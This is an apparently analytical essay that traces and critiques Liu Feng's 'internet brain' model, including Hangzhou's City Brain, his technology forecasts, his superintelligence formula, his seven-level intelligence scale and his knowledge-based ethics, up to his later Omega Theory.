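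At the Hangzhou Yunqi Conference in October 2016, Wang Jian explained the City Brain by saying that the greatest distance was between a traffic camera and a traffic light on the same pole, because nothing connected them (Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure, *Wang Jian's Keynote at the 2016 Hangzhou Yunqi Conference*). On the day of the launch, China National Radio (2016) reported that the system would set the timing of lights, left-turn bans and reversible lanes from past, live and predicted data. Thirteen companies took part. The largest increase in vehicle speed in early trials on some Xiaoshan roads was 11%.

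In Liu's terms, a camera that adjusts a traffic light is a reflex arc from sensor to device. His earlier papers lacked such a case, in which one of the internet's senses guides one of its movements via the cloud. His City Brain paper does not mention this example. Unlike a reflex, Hangzhou's system uses predictions and can act before the stimulus arrives. Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance*, study China's City Brains as a form of government by anticipation, which Liu's grid does not include.

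Hangzhou also connected its departments without giving objects such as lamps their own accounts in a Big SNS. The *Chongqing Daily* reported that by April 2020 the central system had nearly 6,000 programming interfaces that let one department's software request data from another's, and that it handled over six million requests a day. Liu would need to show what a Big SNS could do that these interfaces could not.

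In a 2026 talk that Phoenix Technology (2026) published, Wang described a larger aim, saying the basic starting point had been whether people could live well on 10% of the resources they now use. This is hard to reconcile with the simpler story about traffic, though he may have had both aims in mind.

Wang's priority on the City Brain is better documented than Liu's. IoTRouter's *What is the background of the emergence of urban brain?*, a post on an equipment vendor's website, credits Liu's team with defining the City Brain in a 2015 paper, a year before the Hangzhou launch. The post is a weak source. It dates the internet brain to a 2007 paper on seven laws, but Liu dates the model to 2008 and published his article on the seven laws in 2011. No copy of the 2015 paper has turned up, and Liu's 2017 paper does not cite it. The Chinese version of the 2017 paper (Liu Ying and Liu Feng, 2017)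 still used the name "city cloud brain". The earliest dated text in which Liu sets out a City Brain therefore came a year after the Hangzhou launch.

There is no good evidence that either Liu or Wang influenced the other. Liu does not cite Wang, and the accounts of Wang's project do not mention Liu. Each could easily have arrived at the brain metaphor independently, because Google Brain and Baidu Brain had made it common in the industry. Planners used it too. *Smart Model*, by Niu, Xia and colleagues, uses the name "brain of the smart city" for a set of analytical models for evaluating, simulating and running a city, which is a different design from Liu's or Wang's.

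### One brain or many

Wu Zhiqiang, whose group had produced the earlier City IQ, now questions whether a city should have a single brain. *城市何以智能？* ("What makes a city intelligent?"; ScienceNet, 2026) summarises the group's argument. A traffic AI may clear one jam by moving the pressure to another district, and an energy AI may balance the local load in a way that conflicts with transport or public services, so systems that each work well may not improve the city as a whole. Wu's group attributes this to the assumption that a city's intelligence should sit in one model, one platform or one "City Brain". They propose "many brains" instead, and see intelligence as emerging from continuing interaction among residents, planners, AI agents, public agencies, infrastructure and the environment.

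They object more to the single centre than to the metaphor. Yang (2025) reported on a rating system for AI cities, developed under Wu's direction, that treats AI as a city's "nervous system".

Liu could reply that his City Brain was never a single machine, since Big SNS spreads its neurons among residents, companies, agencies, devices and programs, and human collective intelligence drives it alongside AI. Liu, Liu and Zhong (2021) add in *Discussion on the Definition and Construction Principles of City Brain* that people and machines should control the neurons jointly, with priority for people. In theory, this design is closer to Wu's many brains than the name "City Brain" suggests.

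Priority for people does not solve the problem of the two AIs, however, because it settles disputes between a person and a machine, not between the traffic department and the energy department. City IQ would not detect the conflict, because it rates each service separately. Physiology might have helped Liu. When a reflex contracts one muscle, it also inhibits the opposing muscle, so the two do not pull against each other. Liu borrowed the reflex arc without the inhibition, which is the part a city with competing systems needs most.

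Wu's proposal has a similar gap, at least as ScienceNet summarises it. Interaction among many agents also causes traffic jams, so Wu's group still has to explain which kinds would make a city more intelligent.

### Forecast or hindsight

In the Chinese essay, Liu looks back over the waves of technology since 2004 and matches each to a part of the internet brain. Readers can therefore check how much of this account he already had in September 2008. The last column relies on the parts and examples that he and his co-authors later attributed to the first paper.

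| Year | Wave | What it laid the basis for | Position in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Blogs, Web 2.0 and social networks | Neural network | The wave had already come; Liu described virtual neurons in 2010 |
| 2008 | Internet of Things | Sensory system | Liu's list had senses, but the technology already had its name |
| 2009 | Cloud computing | Central nervous system | The list had a centre, but Google and IBM had already announced their partnership |
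| 2010 | Mobile internet, optical fibre and 3G | Nerve fibres | Absent from the list |
| 2012 | Industry 4.0 (automated, networked manufacturing) and the industrial internet | Motor system | The list had a motor system, with remote printing and surgery as examples |
| 2013 | Big data | Data for intelligence | The list had a memory system but did not mention big data |
| 2015 | Artificial intelligence | Activating and linking the other systems | No separate place |
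| 2017 | The brain-like internet itself | Intelligent cities and countries | The model's own conclusion |

The motor system is the model's best candidate for a successful forecast. Liu included remotely controlled machines before the industrial internet became fashionable, and they did become more important. But he gave no date or quantity, and remote control was already familiar. Mobile networks and artificial intelligence are clearer evidence against his foresight, because they changed the internet at least as much as anything else in the table, yet he fitted them into the model only afterwards. The last row is not evidence either way, because it lists Liu's own theory among the events that the theory explains.

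Whether Liu anticipated sensors and the cloud depends on which of his dates one accepts. The table follows the list in his essay, which dates the Internet of Things to 2008 and cloud computing to 2009. A few paragraphs earlier, he puts them in 2009 and 2010. Liu and colleagues date the Internet of Things to a 2005 United Nations telecommunications report and the cloud to the Google and IBM announcement of October 2007. By the essay's dates, the 2008 paper seems to have anticipated both. But the 2005 and 2007 dates rest on specific events, and if they are right, Liu was describing technologies that already had names and investors. He may still deserve some credit for expecting them to grow.

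An unsigned article from early 2018, *用互联网大脑架构预测2018年四个科技发展趋势* ("Using the internet brain architecture to predict four technology trends in 2018"), repeats much of Liu's essay and uses the model to make forecasts. The first is that the central nervous system will grow quickly. The article cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that spending on public cloud services would rise 23.2% that year, to $160 billion, but that estimate does not depend on the brain model. The second forecast is that edge computing will spread, though Huawei, Intel and others had already formed a consortium to promote it. The third is that industries will adopt the brain architecture, and the examples include a January 2018 deal to bring Alibaba's City Brain to Kuala Lumpur.

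The fourth forecast is that finding the best path for cloud reflex arcs will become an important field of basic research from 2018. It is the only forecast that comes from the model itself. Liu, Liu and Zhong made routing one of their principles in 2021, but the forecast comes true only if other researchers take up the problem too. Work on network routing or robot navigation would not be enough, because both fields are much older than the cloud reflex arc.

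The article also treats every burst of new technology in the previous 20 years as further growth of the internet brain, a rule under which no invention could count as evidence against the model. By 2020, the IoTRouter post had added digital twins (computer replicas of real objects) as the brain's "thinking space".

The autonomic nervous system has been on Liu's list from the start, but the chronology still has no technology for it. Liu could have made a better prediction by saying what such a system would regulate on the internet and how engineers would recognise it when it appeared. Dmitri Mendeleev did something similar in the nineteenth century, when he left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements and described their properties in advance.

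## Superintelligence and the response in China, 2018 to 2026

From 2018 Liu also used the internet brain to explain what AI is and where it is heading. Liu and colleagues write that AI research went through booms and slumps after 1956, until Geoffrey Hinton's 2006 work on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) ended the last slump. They think deep learning succeeded because it could process the enormous amounts of data the internet had accumulated. They conclude that AI is a product of the internet's development, like cloud computing or the Internet of Things, and that researchers should study it as one.

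The point about data has held up well, since today's large language models learned mostly from text that people had put online. But learning from the internet doesn't make AI part of it, because a trained model can run on a computer with no connection.

### An internet inside a supercomputer

Liu and colleagues proposed a new kind of AI system, a miniature internet with its own small social network, encyclopaedia, search engine and sensors. They presented the plan in New Delhi in December 2017 and posted it as a preprint the following month. They thought the software might eventually fit on a chip.

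There is no sign that anyone built the system. The paper specifies no machine, budget or timetable, and Liu's 2024 and 2025 papers are about theory.

The plan also has a weakness that follows from its own explanation of AI's success. Wikipedia and Facebook are rich sources of data because millions of people write on them. A laboratory copy would have the same functions but hardly any users, so it would lack the data that made deep learning work. The companies that built large language models instead used what people had written on the real internet and didn't need to reproduce the websites.

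### The two hemispheres

In his Chinese essay on the smart society, Liu predicts that human collective intelligence and AI will increasingly merge and complement each other after 2020, as the left and right hemispheres of the internet brain. One hemisphere combines AI with cloud computing, and the other combines collective intelligence with social networks. At the end he lists six research topics, the first of which is how the two hemispheres form and relate to each other.

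This changes the model substantially. Previously, the cloud was its only centre, and people were neurons alongside lamps and cars. Giving people half of the brain is more realistic, because they still do much of the thinking that happens online. But the social network now serves as both the web of neurons that connects everything and the basis of one hemisphere.

A thick bundle of nerve fibres connects the hemispheres of a human brain. Liu names no counterpart connecting people and machines, the two hemispheres of his model. The omission matters because people and machines don't automatically do better together. If a doctor overrules a program's correct diagnosis, the pair does worse than the program would alone. Whether people and machines complement each other depends on how they exchange information and which of them prevails when they disagree.

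In 2019 Liu presented the merger as a new superintelligence, in a paper and a book. 21CTO's *Can the Internet Brain Spark a New Superintelligence?*, from a Chinese website for software developers, gives the argument in brief. It begins with the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who observed in 1911 that an ant colony acts like a single organism. Bees and birds also achieve more in groups, and the internet gives people the technical means to do the same. Human wisdom then forms the right hemisphere, and cloud and machine intelligence the left:

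ΩSI = HI + MI + CI

Here ΩSI is the superintelligence, HI human intelligence, MI machine intelligence and CI cloud intelligence. The omega refers to Teilhard's Omega point.

The formula is a plain sum, so its total is the same whether people and machines cooperate or ignore each other. To describe a merger, it would need another term for what they achieve or spoil together. The formula also has no units. Because HI already covers billions of people, the total must exceed any individual's intelligence, and by that standard humanity and its libraries were a superintelligence long before 2019.

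Most writers on AI use "superintelligence" differently from Liu. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), Yang Qingfeng describes the common view that AI progresses continuously from narrow to general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Yang doubts this continuity and finds technological, philosophical and ontological breaks in it. Such a superintelligence could exist without people in it, which is why many researchers worry about controlling it. Liu's version sounds safer because it includes people by definition, but the definition doesn't settle what would happen if the machines became much more capable than the people.

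### The forecasts and the position in 2026

Liu's essay and the 21CTO text make several forecasts that readers can now compare with events.

| Forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buildings, cars, appliances and programs will open accounts on one big social network | AI programs increasingly act online, but no single network joins them to everything else |
| Human collective intelligence and AI will merge as two hemispheres after 2020 | People use AI widely and it learns from their writing, but nobody has identified a joint system with this structure |
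| The superintelligence's intellectual capacity will keep increasing | Machine abilities have grown very quickly; nobody has measured the whole |
| The number of people, devices and natural things in the network will grow exponentially | Devices and programs are still multiplying, but most people are already online, so the human part can't keep growing at that rate |
| The network will spread beyond Earth and eventually across the cosmos | It still serves almost only the Earth and nearby spacecraft |

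Liu's predictions about programs were his most accurate. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a change much like the one he expected, in which the internet connected computers, then people, then things, and "is now connecting actors". An agent in this sense is an AI system that takes its own actions to pursue a goal.

Unlike Liu, who puts the main intelligence in a central nervous system, the same paper recommends "simplicity at the core, intelligence at the edge", the principle it credits for the internet's earlier successes. It also lists what agents will need, including proof of identity, coordination protocols and safety governance. These resemble the permissions and connections that Liu left to future work when he described Big SNS.

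### Seven levels of intelligence

In 2012 Liu and Shi Yong began to ask whether anyone could measure the intelligence of the internet brain. By 2014 they had developed a "standard intelligence model" meant to cover machines, people and the internet brain. They started from John von Neumann's computer design, which has input, output, memory and processing, and added cloud storage and innovation. In this model, any intelligent system takes in knowledge, masters it, creates more and passes it on.

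Liu and Shi sort systems into seven levels by whether each can interact with a human tester, store knowledge, add to it, share it with other systems and create new knowledge.

| Level | What the system can do | Liu and Shi's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes in information but cannot give any out | None in reality |
| 1 | Cannot interact with a human tester | Stones, sticks, water droplets |
| 2 | Interacts and has a memory, but its knowledge cannot grow | Floor-mopping robots, old refrigerators and washing machines |
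| 3 | Can also receive new programs or data, without a network | Smartphones, home computers, stand-alone office software |
| 4 | Can also share knowledge with other systems through a network | Google Brain, Baidu Brain, cloud robots, websites |
| 5 | Innovates, appreciates the value of innovation to people and uses it to develop intelligent systems | Humans |
| 6 | Innovates constantly, with abilities that approach infinity over time | God |

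The scale places a stone at level 1, above a level 0 system, even though the level 0 system can at least take in information and so seems to belong higher. The research began with the internet brain, but the scale gives it no level. Because the internet brain contains both people and websites, it could belong at level 5 or be a mixture of levels 4 and 5. The scale also has no level between humans and God, where most people would look for a superintelligence.

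### Knowledge as the measure of right and wrong

Liu and Shi base an ethics on this scale in their 2018 paper. They argue that people have never agreed on ethical standards because they do not know where human society is heading. Their answer is that it is heading towards omniscience and omnipotence, through growth in the species' "population knowledge base" (PKB), which they define as

PKB(*t*) = Gene(*t*) + Sci(*t*) + Tech(*t*)

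At time *t*, Gene is the species' genetic information, Sci is the natural phenomena and laws it has discovered, and Tech is its technical ability to transform nature. Anything that promotes or protects this knowledge is ethically positive, and anything that hinders or harms it is ethically negative.

The three quantities have no common unit, so it is unclear how to add them. If Gene meant the length of a species' DNA, an onion would score about five times as high as a human. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another within decades, which the formula counts as new genetic knowledge, yet Liu and Shi claim that the knowledge of other organisms has not changed for thousands of years.

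Liu and Shi apply the standard to three cases. One is a scene in the disaster film *2012*, in which the American president stays behind and lets a scientist escape because one scientist is worth dozens of officials. Liu and Shi agree with him, because scientists do more to continue and extend knowledge. Another is the trolley problem, in which a switchman decides whether a runaway train kills five people or one. They would save whichever side would contribute more to human knowledge. If nobody could tell, they would "reluctantly" save the five.

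The last case is a 2017 test in which a man from Boston Dynamics knocked over a robot carrying boxes, and viewers protested that he had violated its rights. Liu and Shi reply that AI has no such rights. They argue that it shares some human functions but cannot replace people in creativity or in judging the value of what they create. It also cannot determine the direction or goals of its own evolution, which people drive, so it remains a human tool.

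Creativity is an odd basis for rights. A newborn baby and a dog create no science, yet most people think it is wrong to hurt them because they can suffer. The protest raised the question of whether the robot could suffer, which the knowledge standard does not address.

More generally, the direction of history doesn't by itself show what people ought to do. Even if human knowledge always grows, it doesn't follow that more knowledge is always good, or that it is the only good. Lethal experiments on prisoners, for example, might add to knowledge. Liu and Shi do limit their rule by saying that, outside emergencies, society should protect individual interests from being overridden by the group. But one reason they give is that individuals who are free to explore add to knowledge, and that reason would not protect someone who has nothing to add.

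In their summary, Liu and Shi ask how to avoid repeating the mistakes of social Darwinism, which used natural selection to justify letting the weak die and lent support to forced sterilisation. They leave the question to future research, but it is more urgent than that, because their treatment of the runaway train already ranks lives by expected usefulness. They could avoid this by giving everyone an equal claim to life, whatever they know or discover, but knowledge would then no longer be the single standard that Liu and Shi wanted for settling every case.

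### Whether AI still fits level 4

Liu and Shi put Google Brain and Baidu Brain at level 4 because such systems could share knowledge but not innovate. By 2026, however, the best AI systems could innovate by any ordinary standard, since they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

Level 5 also requires a system to innovate in developing intelligent systems. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers agents that do some of this work on themselves. It distinguishes "passive" learning, which happens only when someone supplies data or a schedule, from "active" learning, in which the agent starts its own exploration, reflects on its results or modifies its own structure. *Agentic Metaverse Services* (2026) still calls such agents an emerging paradigm, in contrast to earlier language-model agents, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) stayed fixed and whose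 long plans easily broke down.

The remaining condition is that the system recognise and appreciate the value of innovation to people. AI can do this to some extent if it means predicting which of several inventions would be useful, but if it means caring about people, Liu and Shi offer no test. The best systems of 2026 are therefore above level 4, but the paper doesn't define this condition clearly enough to establish whether they reach level 5.

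The claim that AI is a tool has lasted better. People still decide what a self-evolving agent should get better at, and they start it and pay for its computers. But an agent that chooses what to explore is already setting some of its own intermediate goals. By the same argument, humans would also be tools, because they did not choose the direction of their own evolution either.

### Liu's work since 2020

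Liu first continued his work on cities. In a Chinese preprint on City Brain norms, he and his co-authors call for a unified technical framework for "city neurons" worldwide, which would extend Big SNS from one city to all of them. By 2025 he listed two affiliations in Beijing, a research centre for the network economy at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and an Institute for Digital Brain Research.

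By then he had also extended his work from the internet to the universe. In *From Observer to Agent*, a 2024 preprint, he proposes an "Omega Theory" that is meant to unify physics with the science of intelligence. It takes the standard intelligence model as an axiom, so any system is an agent with capacities for input, output, storage, creation and control. An agent with none of these capacities is at the α point, and one with infinite capacities is at the Ω point. Two forces, α gravity and Ω gravity, pull every agent towards one point or the other. The theory treats the universe and its basic units as agents too.

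This version undoes much of the 2018 argument about AI. Liu replaces the seven levels with three types of agent, and places people, animals, plants and working machines in the "finite" type. He also counts reasoning and finding patterns as creation. In 2018 he had used creativity to separate people from AI, but under the new definition any program that finds a pattern in data creates something, so people and machines differ only in degree.

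The mathematics is looser than it looks. Control is supposed to be the ability to select and coordinate the other four capacities, but Liu calculates it as a weighted sum of them:

*K* = αIn + βOut + γSt + δCr

Under this formula, control isn't a separate capacity, and a system with a huge memory could score well on it without coordinating anything. The definition of an agent covers everything, even a rock, which counts as an agent whose capacities are all zero.

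Liu's boldest claim is that classical mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics differ because they assume observers of different intelligence. He supports it with a thought experiment in an imaginary universe, where changing the observer's intelligence changes which theory appears. But he designed that universe to fit his claim, so the experiment can't test it. In practice, the same physicist uses all three theories, depending on the size and speed of the objects studied. Clocks on navigation satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, regardless of the intelligence of the person reading them.

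Liu, Lv and Liu (2025), in *Agent*, repeat the theory under the slogan "It from Agent". The slogan is a reply to the physicist John Wheeler's "It from Bit", the idea that information is the basis of physical reality. They criticise string theory because no experiment has confirmed it. No experiment has confirmed their own theory either, and they concede that some of its concepts still need rigorous quantification.

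### Reprints, endorsements and criticism

Independent assessment of the internet brain is scarce. Most material about it on Chinese websites is Liu's own writing or a close copy. For example, a university website in Xi'an reprinted the essay on the smart society under Liu's name from a committee's account on the messaging service WeChat. No independent review of the 2019 book has turned up.

Alibaba Cloud's *Diagram of the world's first Internet Evolution* only reprints an early account of Liu's model, in which email and file transfer are nerve links and bulletin boards and early online games are the cortex. Like some other reprints, it can look like an endorsement, because Alibaba is one of the companies that Liu places at the centre of the internet brain. But Alibaba may have published it without checking the claim "world's first" in the title.

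The 21CTO text has a similar history. It follows Liu's argument closely and refers readers to his ScienceNet blog, so it probably began as his own article. The English version on BestHub, a site that condenses and republishes articles, turns Teilhard's Chinese name, De Rijin, into "De Rijk" and credits him with proposing the name "Ω Superintelligence" for a system based on the internet brain. Teilhard died in 1955, fourteen years before the internet began. The mistake may well be BestHub's, but it shows how little sites checked the idea when they republished it.

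Liu and 21CTO also cite company products as signs of progress. The essay mentions the "traffic brain" that the ride-hailing company Didi launched in January 2018, and 21CTO lists "brains" from Google, iFlytek, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the security firm 360. According to 21CTO, these companies were combining their core businesses with the internet brain architecture. The names alone don't show this, because "brain" is an obvious label for an AI product. Google Brain, for example, was a research team that worked on neural networks.

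Academic publication gives the model some standing, but less outside scrutiny than it might seem. Liu and colleagues published the supercomputer plan in conference proceedings whose seven editors included Shi Yong, a co-author of the plan. Editors often publish in their own conference's proceedings, so this isn't improper, but it makes acceptance weaker evidence of what researchers outside the group thought.

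Official policy contains ideas that resemble Liu's. He links his essay to the Communist Party congress of October 2017, which called for a "smart society", though the passage he quotes doesn't refer to an internet brain. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) that the internet, sensor networks and big data had greatly changed the conditions for AI. The national AI programme later made crowd intelligence and "hybrid-augmented" intelligence, which combines people with machines, two of its five directions. Crowd intelligence is close to the human hemisphere in Liu's model, and hybrid-augmented intelligence is close to his merger of the two hemispheres. But Pan's paper came out two years before Liu's essay, and the resemblance is not evidence that officials adopted Liu's model.

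Kankanews (2022) reported that a national working group on smart-city standards published a white paper on City Brains in January 2022 because companies and cities understood the term differently and built on different technical frameworks. Two lead organisations and 38 partners wrote it, drawing on experience in Shanghai's Pudong district and elsewhere. Liu had wanted a common standard since 2017, but the group started from systems that cities had already built.

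The first topic in the national programme's 2020 call for projects, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, was new neural networks inspired by the brain's structure and function. Applicants had to build a model with at least a million neurons, improve its performance in noisy conditions by an order of magnitude, and cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude without losing performance. Liu's miniature internet also borrowed from the brain, but he did not set any target that it could fail to meet.
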